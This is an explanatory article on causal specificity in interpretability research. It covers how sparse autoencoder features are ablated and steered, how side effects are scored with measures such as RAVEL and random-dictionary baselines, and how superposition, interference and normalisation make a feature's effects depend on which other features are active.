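# Causal specificity of interpretable features when many are active together

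## Features, sparse autoencoders and interventions

Causal specificity is the degree to which changing one feature inside a neural network changes the output researchers associate with that feature without changing other outputs. The idea belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains a network's behaviour from its internal computations. Researchers split a network's activity into features, label each one ("plural subject", say, or "Golden Gate Bridge"), and check the labels by switching single features off or turning them up. But a language model has dozens or hundreds of features active at once, and its later layers combine them, so a feature may have one effect when researchers alter it alone and another when other features change too.

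Most of this research concerns transformers, the design behind today's chat assistants. A transformer handles text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a list of numbers for each token, which successive layers revise. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe each layer as making two additions to this list, called the residual stream, in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. An attention module adds information drawn from other tokens. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then adds the result of a nonlinear transformation computed separately for each token. The list of numbers at a given layer and token is called an activation. One can picture it as an arrow, or vector, in a space with one dimension for each number in the list.

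After the last layer, the model turns the final activation into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely that token is to come next. Researchers often track the difference between two logits. In its running example, *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2024) compares "are" with "is" as the continuation of "The teacher" and "The teachers". An edit inside the model that changes this difference changes the model's preference between the plural and the singular verb.

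### Neurons and superposition

Trying to explain an activation by saying what each of its entries (neurons) stands for mostly fails, because a single neuron may respond to several different things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. This also complicates experiments, because editing a polysemantic neuron disturbs everything the neuron takes part in. Barez and colleagues include this effect in their definition, counting a neuron as polysemantic only if interventions on it influence behaviour tied to at least two distinct concepts.

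The usual explanation is superposition. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but when n is in the thousands, it has room for far more directions that are nearly at right angles. A network can therefore represent more features than it has dimensions, with some overlap between them. The overlap is tolerable because the features are sparse. Each input activates only a small fraction of them, so most overlapping pairs are not active together. Interference is therefore greatest when many features are active at once, which is also when a test of a single feature is hardest to interpret.

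Superposition remains a hypothesis about large models. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) developed the idea in very small networks. It concluded that superposition probably occurs in real networks too, but that it is much more uncertain whether the findings on geometry and learning dynamics carry over. Barez and colleagues add that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons for all its features, so their existence alone does not prove superposition.

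### The sparse autoencoder

If features are directions that do not line up with neurons, researchers need some way to find them. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that they train on activations from one site in a larger model. It has two halves. The encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix of learned weights, adds a constant to each result and sets the low results to zero. This gives the sparse code z, a list with one number per feature in the dictionary, nearly all of them zero. The decoder holds a fixed vector d for each feature, its decoder direction, and rebuilds the activation x by adding these vectors up in proportion to the code:

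x = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + ε

Here m is the number of features in the dictionary, b is a constant vector, and ε is the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the sum does not reproduce. Training favours both a small error and a sparse code. Early versions penalised the sum of the z values, while later ones penalise the number of active features or keep only the k largest z values. Designers usually fix the length of every decoder direction at one. Otherwise, training could reduce a penalty on the z values by shrinking them and lengthening the directions to match, without making the code sparser.

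Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Most published work uses smaller, open-weight models. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. For the 1.7-billion-parameter version, they used dictionaries of 16,000 and 65,000 features and aimed for an average of 80 or 160 active at a time.

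The error term can matter a good deal to later layers even when it accounts for little of the variance. In Pythia-70M, a very small open model, Marks et al. found that it made up 1–15% of the variance, yet removing it from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. He et al. found that allowing more active features barely changed the share of variance explained, but generally improved the language model's performance when it ran on the reconstruction in place of the original activation.

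An SAE does not find a unique set of features. Barez and colleagues report that two training runs that differ only in their random seed often share fewer than half their features. They also describe absorption, in which a narrow feature activates in place of a broad one on some inputs. For example, a "starts with S" feature may not activate on the word "short" because a feature for that particular word activates instead. Removing the "starts with S" feature on that word would then change nothing, even though the model may well be using the word's first letter.

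### Ablating and steering one feature

To learn what a feature does, researchers change it and observe the model's output. An ablation removes the feature's contribution. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) ablated features after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google. One of their test prompts is "The city of Paris is located in the country of", which the model should complete with "France". For a feature j that is active on such a prompt, the procedure has five steps.

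1. They run the prompt up to layer 12 and record the activation there.
2. The encoder turns the activation into its sparse code z.
3. The decoder rebuilds the activation from the whole code. This reconstruction is the baseline.
4. They set zⱼ to zero, leave every other entry as it was, and decode again. The new reconstruction differs from the baseline by exactly zⱼdⱼ.
5. They run both versions through the remaining layers and subtract the baseline's logits from those of the ablated version.

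If Hoang and colleagues had compared the ablated reconstruction with the original activation, the difference in logits would have mixed the effect of removing the feature with the effect of removing the error ε. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, also avoid this problem, by subtracting the feature's contribution from the original activation and leaving the error in place. Both methods remove the same vector but from different starting points, so the resulting change in logits can differ in a nonlinear network.

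The prompt, the model's weights and the other features' contributions at the edited site stay fixed. Later layers recompute their outputs from the altered activation, including where attention goes and which features become active, so the measured effect combines all the downstream changes the edit causes.

Zero is only one possible setting. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, cover several with one formula, in which τ is the value the experimenter wants feature j to have:

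new activation = old activation + (τ − zⱼ)dⱼ

Setting τ to zero ablates the feature. Setting it to the feature's average value shows what happens when the feature carries no information specific to this prompt. Marks and colleagues also took τ from a second prompt, for example by running the model on "The teacher" with a feature set to the level it has on "The teachers".

Steering uses the same formula with τ above the feature's current value. Unlike ablation, it also works on an inactive feature, because it can add a direction that was absent. Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested steering on multiple-choice questions with two Gemma 3 models, of 1 and 4 billion parameters. They ran each question unedited and recorded the margin, which is the logit of the correct answer letter minus that of the strongest wrong one. They then raised one feature by one, two or four standard deviations at every token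 of a chosen stretch of the prompt, such as the question or the answer options, ran the model again and measured the change in the margin. A positive change meant a shift towards the correct answer.

In the best-known demonstration of steering, Anthropic's researchers clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet (held it at an artificially high value), and the model's replies began to focus on the bridge (*Golden Gate Claude*, 2024).

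### Active, influential, specific

Experiments of this kind can support three different claims about a feature, which people often conflate: that the feature is active when the concept in its label is present, that changing the feature changes the output, and that the change stays within the part of the output that the label covers. Researchers also use the word "specificity" in two senses. Templeton and colleagues use it for a claim about activity, meaning that the concept is reliably in the text when the feature fires. Barez and colleagues use it for a match between the feature's causal effect on the output and its concept.

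Evidence about what activates a feature comes from reading the inputs on which it is active. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about a thousand activations of each of several features matched the proposed label. The strongest activations of the bridge feature were essentially all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, and weaker ones included similar bridges and other monuments. These results support the label well as a description of what activates the feature, though the researchers had picked features with straightforward interpretations.

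A feature can pass this test and still have little influence. Nourbakhsh and colleagues found that predicting an error was largely separate from causing it. They identified features whose activity predicted wrong answers across eight question sets, but such a feature may merely track uncertainty, the topic or the position of an option. They screened out features tied to format and content, then intervened on the rest. These interventions moved the margin more than interventions on randomly chosen active features did, but they rarely flipped an answer, and the direction of their effect was unstable when the researchers reworded the prompt or reordered the options.

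An intervention can just as easily have influence without specificity. Clamping the bridge feature had the effect its label suggested, but the model then brought up the bridge in every output regardless of context, according to the UCSF NeuroAI Lab's *Interpreting LLMs by Anthropic* (2024). A narrow measure can miss such side effects. When He and colleagues steered Qwen3 models towards refusing requests, they counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry". That count can show that a feature promotes refusal, but not whether the same edit also damaged the model's grammar or its knowledge of geography.

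To test specificity, an experimenter has to measure what an edit should leave unchanged. RAVEL, a benchmark that Hoang and colleagues draw on, checks whether an edit can make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answers about the city's language and continent.

### Many features at once

All of these tests change one feature and leave the others as they happen to be. This is harmless at the edited site, where the decoder adds the features' contributions, so removing two features subtracts exactly z₁d₁ + z₂d₂. It can matter at the output. Ma and colleagues prove that the separate effects of features would sum exactly to their joint effect if the rest of the network were affine (a weighted sum plus a constant) over the activations tested. A transformer is not affine, because the units in its MLPs respond nonlinearly to their input, its attention weights depend on comparisons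 between tokens, and it repeatedly rescales activations by their overall size, so removing one feature changes the scale of the rest. Barez and colleagues describe a method for tracing influence from feature to feature that becomes approximately linear only after researchers have replaced the MLPs with sparse stand-ins and frozen the attention pattern and the rescaling factors.

The effect of ablating a feature can depend on how many other features are active, even when the feature's own strength and direction stay the same. Suppose a unit outputs zero until its input exceeds 1, then outputs the excess, and several features each add 0.8 to its input. If only one feature is active, the unit outputs zero and ablating the feature has no effect. If two are active, the input is 1.6 and the output is 0.6, so ablating either one reduces the output by 0.6, to zero. If three are active, ablating one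 reduces the output from 1.4 to 0.6, a drop of 0.8. With two active features, the drops from ablating each one separately add up to 1.2, twice the drop from ablating both together.

Many features are normally active together. In one toy model in *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), 100 features switch on independently with a probability of 0.2 each, so about 20 are active at a time. Testing every combination is infeasible for a real SAE. The 16 most active features that Ma and colleagues selected on each prompt have 65,536 subsets. Eighty active features, the lower of He and colleagues' two settings, have about 10²⁴ subsets, and a standard ablation compares only two of them, the full set and the set with one feature removed.

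## What causal specificity means and how it is scored

Philosophers of biology asked what makes a cause specific before anyone asked this about neural networks. They started from a weak test of causation, which Bourrat (2018) states in *Variation of information as a measure of one-to-one causal specificity*: C is a cause of E if, in a given set of background conditions, at least one intervention on C changes E. By this test, striking a match and the oxygen around it both cause the flame. Specificity is one of the properties philosophers have proposed for ranking such causes without relying on intuition.

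### One effect, or fine control

In 2010 the philosopher James Woodward distinguished two senses of causal specificity. In the first, which Bourrat calls one-to-one specificity, a cause ideally influences only one thing, and nothing else influences that thing. In the second, which Bourrat calls the range of causal influence, a cause is more specific when more of its settings each produce a different result, which lets someone adjust the result more finely. Woodward's example was a radio, whose tuning dial gives fine control over the station while the on-off switch gives almost none. C. Kenneth Waters had made a similar proposal in 2007. According to *Causal selection in context* (2025), his maximally specific cause has several states, each of which produces one distinct state of the effect or close to it.

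The usual biological example is transcription, in which a cell copies a stretch of DNA into messenger RNA with the help of an enzyme called a polymerase. Different DNA sequences yield different RNA sequences, whereas polymerases of different structure can yield the same one. Both cause the RNA, but the DNA has the wider range of influence. Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, proposed a way to put a number on this, the mutual information between interventions on the cause and the resulting effect:

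I(E; Ĉ) = H(E) − H(E | Ĉ)

H(E) is the entropy of the effect, roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to find its value. H(E | Ĉ) is the number still needed once the cause's setting is known. The hat on C means that an experimenter set the cause rather than just observing it, which rules out correlations produced by a third factor. A cause with two equally likely settings, each with its own effect, scores 1 bit, and a cause with four such settings scores 2 bits.

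The score also depends on how often each setting occurs. Griffiths and colleagues show that specificity is well defined only given a probability distribution over the states of the cause. If an experimenter uses one of the four settings 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, the same mechanism scores about 0.24 bits instead of 2.

Bourrat objects that mutual information measures only the range of influence. Suppose one cause has four equally likely settings and two effects, with two settings leading to each effect. Another has two equally likely settings, each leading to a different effect. Both score 1 bit, although only the second cause is one-to-one. Bourrat proposes the variation of information, which adds up the uncertainty that remains about each variable once the other is known. It is 1 bit for the first cause and 0 bits for the second. Bourrat concludes that a full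 description of specificity needs both measures.

Interpretability researchers mostly use "specificity" to mean one-to-one specificity, and they usually test only half of it. They check whether a feature has effects besides the intended one, but not whether the intended effect has other causes. Two features that each raise the logit of "France" and nothing else would both count as fully specific. Researchers measure range of influence only when they try several values of a feature. An ablation compares only two settings, so it treats every feature as binary and can reveal at most 1 bit of information.

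The philosophical definitions also allow a cause's specificity to depend on background conditions. A radio's dial has no influence while the power is off, so its specificity depends on the position of the switch. Woodward also noted that particular combinations of two causes may have stable and specific effects even when each cause alone has unstable and unspecific ones. This possibility bears directly on tests of single features.

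### Target share

A simple ratio makes one-to-one specificity concrete. The experimenter picks a target readout and some others, changes the feature and records how far each readout moves, ignoring the sign:

target share = |change in target| / sum of |changes in all readouts, target included|

Suppose ablating a feature lowers the logit of "France", the target, by 2.0 and the logits of "Japan" and "Brazil" by 0.5 each. The target share is 2.0 / (2.0 + 0.5 + 0.5), or 2/3. A share of 1 means only the target moved. If all three logits had moved equally, the share would be 1/3. The target share is used here to work through examples and is not an established benchmark score.

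The ratio does not measure the size of the effect. Changes of 0.02, 0.005 and 0.005 also give 2/3, though they are too small to notice in the model's behaviour. A feature that moved "France" and the other two by 6.0 each would score only 1/3, even though its effect on the target would be three times as large as in the earlier example.

Selective activation is also a separate property, because the ratio is calculated only from what happens after the edit. The Golden Gate Bridge feature activated selectively, but its effects were not selective. Conversely, a feature might activate on recipes, contracts and computer code, yet ablating it might change only the logit of one punctuation mark.

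A high share also does not imply that the effect is stable across contexts. If ablating a feature lowers the target by 2.0 on one prompt and raises it by 2.0 on the next, and changes no other readout, its share is 1 both times. Researchers need separate scores for stability and for whether effects are additive.

The choice of readouts can affect the result more than the feature itself does. If "France" is the only readout, every feature that moves it has a share of 1. If the experimenter adds the other 100,000 tokens in a vocabulary and each moves by only 0.001, those movements sum to 100 and the share falls from 2/3 to about 0.02.

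A target share calculated from logits can change even when the model's next-token probabilities don't, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves those probabilities unchanged. If "France", "Japan" and "Brazil" were the whole vocabulary, lowering their logits by 2.0, 0.5 and 0.5 would have the same effect on the probabilities as lowering "France" alone by 1.5. The target share would be 2/3 in the first case and 1 in the second. An experimenter can avoid this by measuring differences between logits, but then has to choose which logit to subtract.

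The intervention and the background matter because the network is nonlinear. For example, a feature might add its strength to the target readout and 0.4 times its strength to a threshold unit, which outputs only the amount by which its input exceeds 1. The unit's output is the only side readout, and other features may also feed into the unit.

| Change to the feature | Input to the unit from other features | Change in target | Change in side readout | Target share |
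|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate, from 2 to 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Ablate, from 2 to 0 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.83 |
| Ablate, from 2 to 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.71 |
| Steer, from 2 to 10 | 0 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 0.73 |

The feature appears perfectly specific under ablation when nothing else feeds the unit, but less specific when other features have already brought the unit to or near its threshold. Strong steering also reveals the side effect that ablation missed in the first case, because it pushes the unit past its threshold without input from other features.

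A score for a set of prompts depends on which prompts are included and how the experimenter averages over them. Suppose intervening on a feature changes the target by 2.0 and everything else by 1.0 on one prompt, and by 0.1 and 0.9 on another. The target's share of the total change is 0.67 on the first prompt and 0.10 on the second, with a mean of 0.38. Adding up the changes across prompts before dividing gives 2.1 / 4.0, or 0.53. Averaging signed changes would be worse, since a side effect of +0.5 on half the prompts and −0.5 on the rest would average to zero.

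### RAVEL and related tests

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is the most developed test of specificity for language models. Its dataset contains five kinds of entities (cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations), each with several attributes. A city's attributes, for example, are its country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude.

To test whether a candidate feature controls only "continent", researchers first run the model on a sentence such as "Tokyo is a large city" and record the candidate's value. They then run "Paris is in the continent of" with the candidate set to that value, and count a success if the model answers "Asia". The proportion of successes is the Cause score. The same edit on "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer "French" unchanged. The proportion of unchanged answers, averaged over the other attributes, is the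 isolation score. The Disentangle score is the average of the two scores.

The candidate is usually a group of SAE features or a subspace with several dimensions, because a single number could hardly encode the countries of thousands of cities. RAVEL therefore tests some range of influence as well as isolation. For example, the candidate's value for Tokyo has to make the model answer "Japan", and its value for Rome has to make the model answer "Italy".

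Very different edits can have the same average. An edit that did nothing would score 0 on Cause and 1 on isolation, while one that turned Paris into Tokyo in every respect would score 1 on Cause and 0 on isolation, so both would average 0.5. On Llama2-7B, an open model from Meta, Huang and colleagues obtained 48.6% with an SAE on entities kept out of training and 46.8% on unfamiliar prompt templates. Replacing the entire activation scored 40.5% and 39.5%. The best method, which learns a subspace by training directly for both the intended change and the absence of other changes, reached 60.1% and 65.6%.

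So the SAE edits did slightly worse than leaving the model alone. Reconstruction error, which Huang and colleagues mention as a caveat, may be part of the reason. Their feature selection may also have mattered. They trained a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the SAE's features and kept those with large weights, which selects features for the information they carry and not for their causal effects. The methods they trained on the results of interventions all scored higher, which fits the distinction between selective activation and causal specificity.

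RAVEL scores answers rather than logits, so it can miss a side effect that is slightly too small to change an answer. Suppose the logit for "French" is 5.0 above the next-highest logit, and an edit reduces that gap to 0.1. The isolation score on that prompt is still perfect. A second edit that reduces the gap by another 0.2 would then change the answer, although it might also look harmless when tested alone.

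Some failures of isolation may also come from the model rather than the method. Huang and colleagues found that all five supervised methods had trouble separating country from language and latitude from longitude. When they trained a subspace only to change the continent, editing it also changed the time zone 62% of the time. Training for isolation as well removed much of this spillover, but not for the pairs that were hardest to separate. It is also unclear what should count as spillover. If an edit makes the model place Paris in Japan, and the model then places it in Asia too, that lowers the isolation score, even though a city's country determines its continent.

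In RAVEL, the background comes from the prompts. The edit imports a value from the Tokyo sentence, and everything else in the activation comes from the Paris sentence. Huang and colleagues test many entities and templates, with a quarter of either set aside for the final evaluation, so they make the edits against varied backgrounds. But the wording, the entity and the other active features all change together. They don't keep the prompt and the edit the same while switching other features on or off, so we can't tell from a lower score on new templates whether those features were responsible.

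SAEBench, a suite of SAE benchmarks by Karvonen and colleagues, includes RAVEL and a test called targeted probe perturbation. This test uses texts from several classes and a linear classifier, or probe, for each class. The experimenter ablates the features most relevant to one class and records how much accuracy every probe loses. The score is the average loss for the matching probe minus the average loss for the others. The texts again determine which other features are active, but these can have only a limited effect because the probes read the edited activation directly, without the model's later layers in between. Removing a feature therefore shifts a probe's raw score by the same amount whatever else is active. The test can detect overlap between feature directions, but not nonlinear interactions between features in later layers.

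Makelov and colleagues instead studied one task that researchers already understood well. GPT-2 Small, an early open model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The prompts differ in a few known attributes, the two names and their order, so the researchers could build a reference dictionary from those attributes. They then compared it with SAEs on how well editing a few features changes a single attribute. The SAEs had interpretable features for the task but gave less control than the reference dictionary. The prompt templates vary the attributes systematically, which comes closer than RAVEL does to varying the background. But the prompt still determines which other features are active.

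### Comparison with random dictionaries

Scores on such tests are hard to interpret without knowing how a meaningless dictionary would do. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs in which they had fixed one part at random values. In one version the decoder directions are random and never change, so training can adjust only when each feature activates. In another the encoder weights are random, which largely determines when each feature activates, and training adjusts the thresholds and the decoder directions. A "soft-frozen" version lets the decoder directions move a little, as long as each keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.)

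They tested these dictionaries with a variant of RAVEL in which a trained mask picks the features of "Paris" that should take their values from "Tokyo". The scores below are for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 features in each dictionary and 160 active at a time. BatchTopK and JumpReLU are SAE designs that limit the number of active features in different ways.

| Dictionary | BatchTopK | JumpReLU |
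|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.720 | 0.722 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.728 | 0.739 |
| Random encoder | 0.641 | 0.623 |
| Random decoder | 0.562 | 0.591 |

Each figure is a mean over three random seeds, with standard deviations between 0.02 and 0.05, so the soft-frozen dictionaries' small lead is not meaningful. Their performance is still surprising, because Korznikov and colleagues calculate a chance of less than 1 in 10³¹⁵ that any of the 73,728 directions could come within the permitted distance of a given true feature. They conclude that causal editing scores cannot distinguish learned features from random vectors that cover the space well.

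The calculation is less decisive than it looks, because a vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start can still have a component of 0.6 in a direction learned in training. Its similarity to a true feature can therefore reach about 0.6, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, the editing score fell only to 0.681, but that limit still leaves a component of 0.31 free. The soft-frozen result shows that mostly random directions can support good edits, but not that training contributed nothing to them.

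Trained dictionaries keep a clear advantage at this layer over those with strictly random parts. Doing nothing scores about 0.5. A trained BatchTopK dictionary scores 0.22 above that, while one with a random decoder scores only 0.06 above it. Across all models and layers, the fully trained SAE was significantly better at causal editing in 20 of 30 comparisons.

Korznikov and colleagues also ran the test at layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, and they take the results as confirmation. Nearly every dictionary at those layers, trained or random, scored between 0.48 and 0.53, which is about what an edit with no effect would get. The test may not have worked there, so the similarity between trained and random dictionaries is weak evidence about the dictionaries.

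The mask is a larger problem for anyone who wants to know about single features, because it is trained to select whichever combination of features gives the cleanest edit. A high score therefore requires only that some set of features in the dictionary, selected using the correct answers, can change the country without changing the language. No feature in that set has to be specific by itself, and the side effects of different features may cancel. RAVEL scores obtained this way are evidence about the dictionary and the trained selection together, but little evidence for the label on any one feature.

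Testing the feature labels also did little to separate trained dictionaries from soft-frozen ones. Korznikov and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, describe each feature from text that activated it, then use the description to predict which other passages would activate it. The predictions were right 90% of the time for a fully trained BatchTopK dictionary and 88% for its soft-frozen counterpart. A dictionary can therefore pass the usual checks for selective activation and clean editing while its directions stay close to random ones.

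Their experiment with synthetic data shows that a dictionary can reconstruct activations well and still have the wrong features. They generated activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them among the most frequent. The fourth recovered 43%. Ablating a learned direction that blends several true ones would disturb all of them, and good reconstruction does not rule out such blends. Unlike real features, the synthetic ones switched on independently of each other.

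SAE features could be defended as meaningful in groups even where single ones are not. Korznikov and colleagues respond that this would undermine a dictionary's main uses, because people label, steer and ablate features one at a time. They also trained classifiers on the five most informative features for a concept, and the fully trained dictionaries beat the best frozen ones by only 3.0–7.9%. This comparison measures how much information the features carry, not what happens when someone edits them.

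Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not of SAEs. They recommend that anyone proposing a new design also train the three frozen versions with the same data and settings, and report the gap on each metric over several random seeds. For claims about single features, a stricter comparison would fix the feature and its label before the test, drop the trained mask, and report the intended change and the side effects separately. Even that would control only for the dictionary, because it would test trained and random features only in the backgrounds that the benchmark's prompts happen to produce.

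## How active features change one another's effects

Benchmark prompts vary the background features haphazardly, but in a network small enough to calculate by hand, we can add the other features one at a time. One such network has three features whose directions have length one and lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The dot product of any two directions, which equals their cosine similarity because they have length one, is −0.5. Each active feature adds its direction to the activation. To read out a feature, the network takes the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction and applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

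| Active features | Dot products | Outputs | Outputs after ablating feature 1 | Target share of feature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.5 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |

Feature 1 has the same strength and direction in every row, so ablating it always changes the three dot products by −1, +0.5 and +0.5. Without the ReLU, its target share would be 1 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5), or 0.5, whatever other features were active.

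With the ReLU, the share depends on which other features are active. When feature 1 is active alone, ablating it raises the other two dot products from −0.5 to 0, but the ReLU outputs zero for both values, so those features' outputs don't change. When feature 2 is also active, its dot product is above zero, so the ReLU passes the change on. When all three are active, their directions cancel. Ablating feature 1 then lowers its own dot product from 0 to −1, which leaves its output at zero, so only the outputs for the other two features change.

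The middle row also contains an interaction. Ablating feature 1 lowers the first output by 0.5, and ablating feature 2 raises it by 0.5. These separate effects sum to zero, but ablating both features together lowers the output by 0.5. The overlap between the directions would cause interference even in a linear network, but the interaction requires the ReLU.

### Overlap in trained toy models

Training can produce this triangle. The networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* compress features into fewer dimensions and reconstruct them through a ReLU. For three equally important and equally sparse features in a plane, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, because most inputs with any active feature have only one. If each feature is independently active 5% of the time, 95% of those inputs have exactly one. The ReLU removes the negative overlap on these single-feature inputs, so it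 causes no error. The network gives the same output when all three features are equally active as when none are, but all three are active on only 1 input in 8,000.

A feature is much less likely to be active alone when there are more features. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) uses a toy model with 100 features, each active 2% of the time. If the features switch on independently, about 27% of inputs have exactly one active feature and about 60% have two or more.

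Overlaps that have no effect on their own can add up when several features are active. Five equal features in a plane form a regular pentagon, in which neighbouring directions have a dot product of 0.31. Trained toy models add a small negative constant before the ReLU to suppress such overlaps. If the constant is −0.35, one active neighbour leaves an absent feature's readout at zero, but two raise it to 0.62 − 0.35 = 0.27. Ablating either neighbour then removes the whole 0.27.

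Larger spaces make each overlap smaller, but more features are active in them. Random directions in Gemma-2-2B overlap by about 0.02. If 159 other features were as strongly active as the one being tested, their overlaps, some positive and some negative, would typically add up to about √159 × 0.02, or 0.25, which is a quarter of the tested feature's own contribution. An attacker who chose the features could make the overlaps add up instead of partly cancelling. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed.

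The estimate for random directions may be too pessimistic, because training can keep features apart if they often occur together. When the researchers trained toy models on groups of features that always switched on together, the features within each group ended up nearly at right angles, even though the model as a whole was in superposition. Features that tended to take opposing directions never occurred together, so their overlap did little harm. If language models arranged features the same way, features would interfere least with the ones they usually accompany. The paper raises this possibility but does not test it in a language model.

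Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found a different arrangement using correlations from real text. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each passage of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and trained a small network to compress and reconstruct these records. Under strong compression, or with a training penalty on large weights, words with related meanings formed clusters. The readout of feature i in such a network is

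readoutᵢ = ReLU(|wᵢ|² fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ)

where f is a feature's strength, w its direction and b a constant, and the sum runs over all the other features. The first term is the feature's own contribution and the sum is interference. Prieto and colleagues show that this interference can be constructive. "December", for example, contributes to the readout of "Christmas", a word it often appears with.

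Single-feature tests can be badly misleading about features that support one another in this way. In the simplest case that Prieto and colleagues analyse, there is no ReLU and the feature strengths, measured from their averages, vary in no more dimensions than the network has. Each feature then supplies part of its own readout, and interference from the others supplies exactly the rest. Suppose twelve month features lie evenly around a circle in two dimensions. Each contributes a sixth of its own readout, so ablating one month would lower its readout by only a sixth and make it look unimportant. Its target share across the twelve readouts would be about 0.13, because the support it gives to the other months counts as a side effect.

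These results are compatible with the earlier ones. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, correlated features take directions at right angles when there is room and similar directions when there is not. Prieto and colleagues also found that their clusters weakened when they widened the network's middle layer from 200 to 800 dimensions. Nobody knows how many features a large language model stores, so it is unclear which arrangement is more common in such models. Constructive interference also requires features to occur together much as they did in training, so interference may not be constructive when features appear in unfamiliar combinations.

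*Spectral Superposition* (2026) separates incidental interference from structural interference, in which features overlap because their concepts are related. A low target share doesn't distinguish between the two. An edit to "December" that weakens "Christmas" could get the same score as one that weakens an unrelated word.

### Interference weights

When two layers both store features in superposition, the connections between those features also overlap. The virtual weight between a pair of features measures how strongly the one in the earlier layer directly affects the one in the later layer. Some virtual weights are part of computations that improve the network's predictions. The others, which Olah and colleagues call interference weights, are by-products of passing many features through too few dimensions. In the three-feature example, each feature has a virtual weight of 1 to its own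 readout and an interference weight of −0.5 to each of the other two.

Olah and colleagues considered two ways to define interference weights. One compares the observed weights with those of an ideal network without superposition and counts the difference as interference. The other counts a weight as interference if removing it does not raise the training loss, the quantity that training minimises. Both require too much computation to apply to every weight in a large model.

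They then trained two copies of their 100-feature model from different random starting points. The useful weights were clearly positive in both copies, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a model that packed 128 features into 16 dimensions, some interference weights were as large as useful ones, so size alone did not always separate the two kinds. The researchers describe the work as very preliminary and ask readers to have low confidence in its claims.

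Editing a feature affects the network through the feature's interference weights as well as its useful ones. A feature with an accurate label can therefore have unspecific effects. A better dictionary would not necessarily remove these effects, because the features overlap in the network itself.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found interference weights in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Transformer Circuits Thread). The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" directly to the output raises the logit of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight changes the model's prediction on that data, the prediction gets worse.

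In practice the weight changes very little, because other parts of the network lower the logit of "utions". In one of the researchers' examples, the model has to predict "E" after "IN" in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". The direct path from the current token, the attention module and the MLP each give their highest score to a wrong token ("Mrs", "ely" and "ATION" respectively). "E" gets the highest total score only because all three score it fairly high.

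The last step of a language model, which turns logits into probabilities, adds to this dependence. Raising a token's logit by 2 takes its probability from 0.3 to 0.76, but from 0.0001 only to about 0.0007. A feature that always raises the logit of "France" by the same amount therefore changes the model's predictions much more when other features have already made "France" plausible.

Turner and colleagues also estimated how much each virtual weight affects the model's predictions, then removed the least influential weights together. Removing 70% of the weights raised the loss on held-out text by only about 0.01, from 3.38. The great majority of the most influential weights improved the predictions. These results are reassuring for ordinary text, and removing the weights together avoids the weakness of one-at-a-time tests. But the model is tiny, and a weight that has no influence on ordinary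 text may have some when an experimenter steers a feature that is normally absent.

### Normalisation

Active features can change one another's effects even when they are at right angles and do not directly interfere with each other's readouts. Transformers rescale the activation before most modules and again before calculating the logits. The simplest version divides the activation by its length. Suppose one feature contributes a vector of length 3. Alone, it has length 1 after rescaling. If a second feature adds a vector of length 4 at right angles to the first, the total length is √(3² + 4²), or 5. Rescaling then reduces the first contribution to length 0.6 and the second to 0.8.

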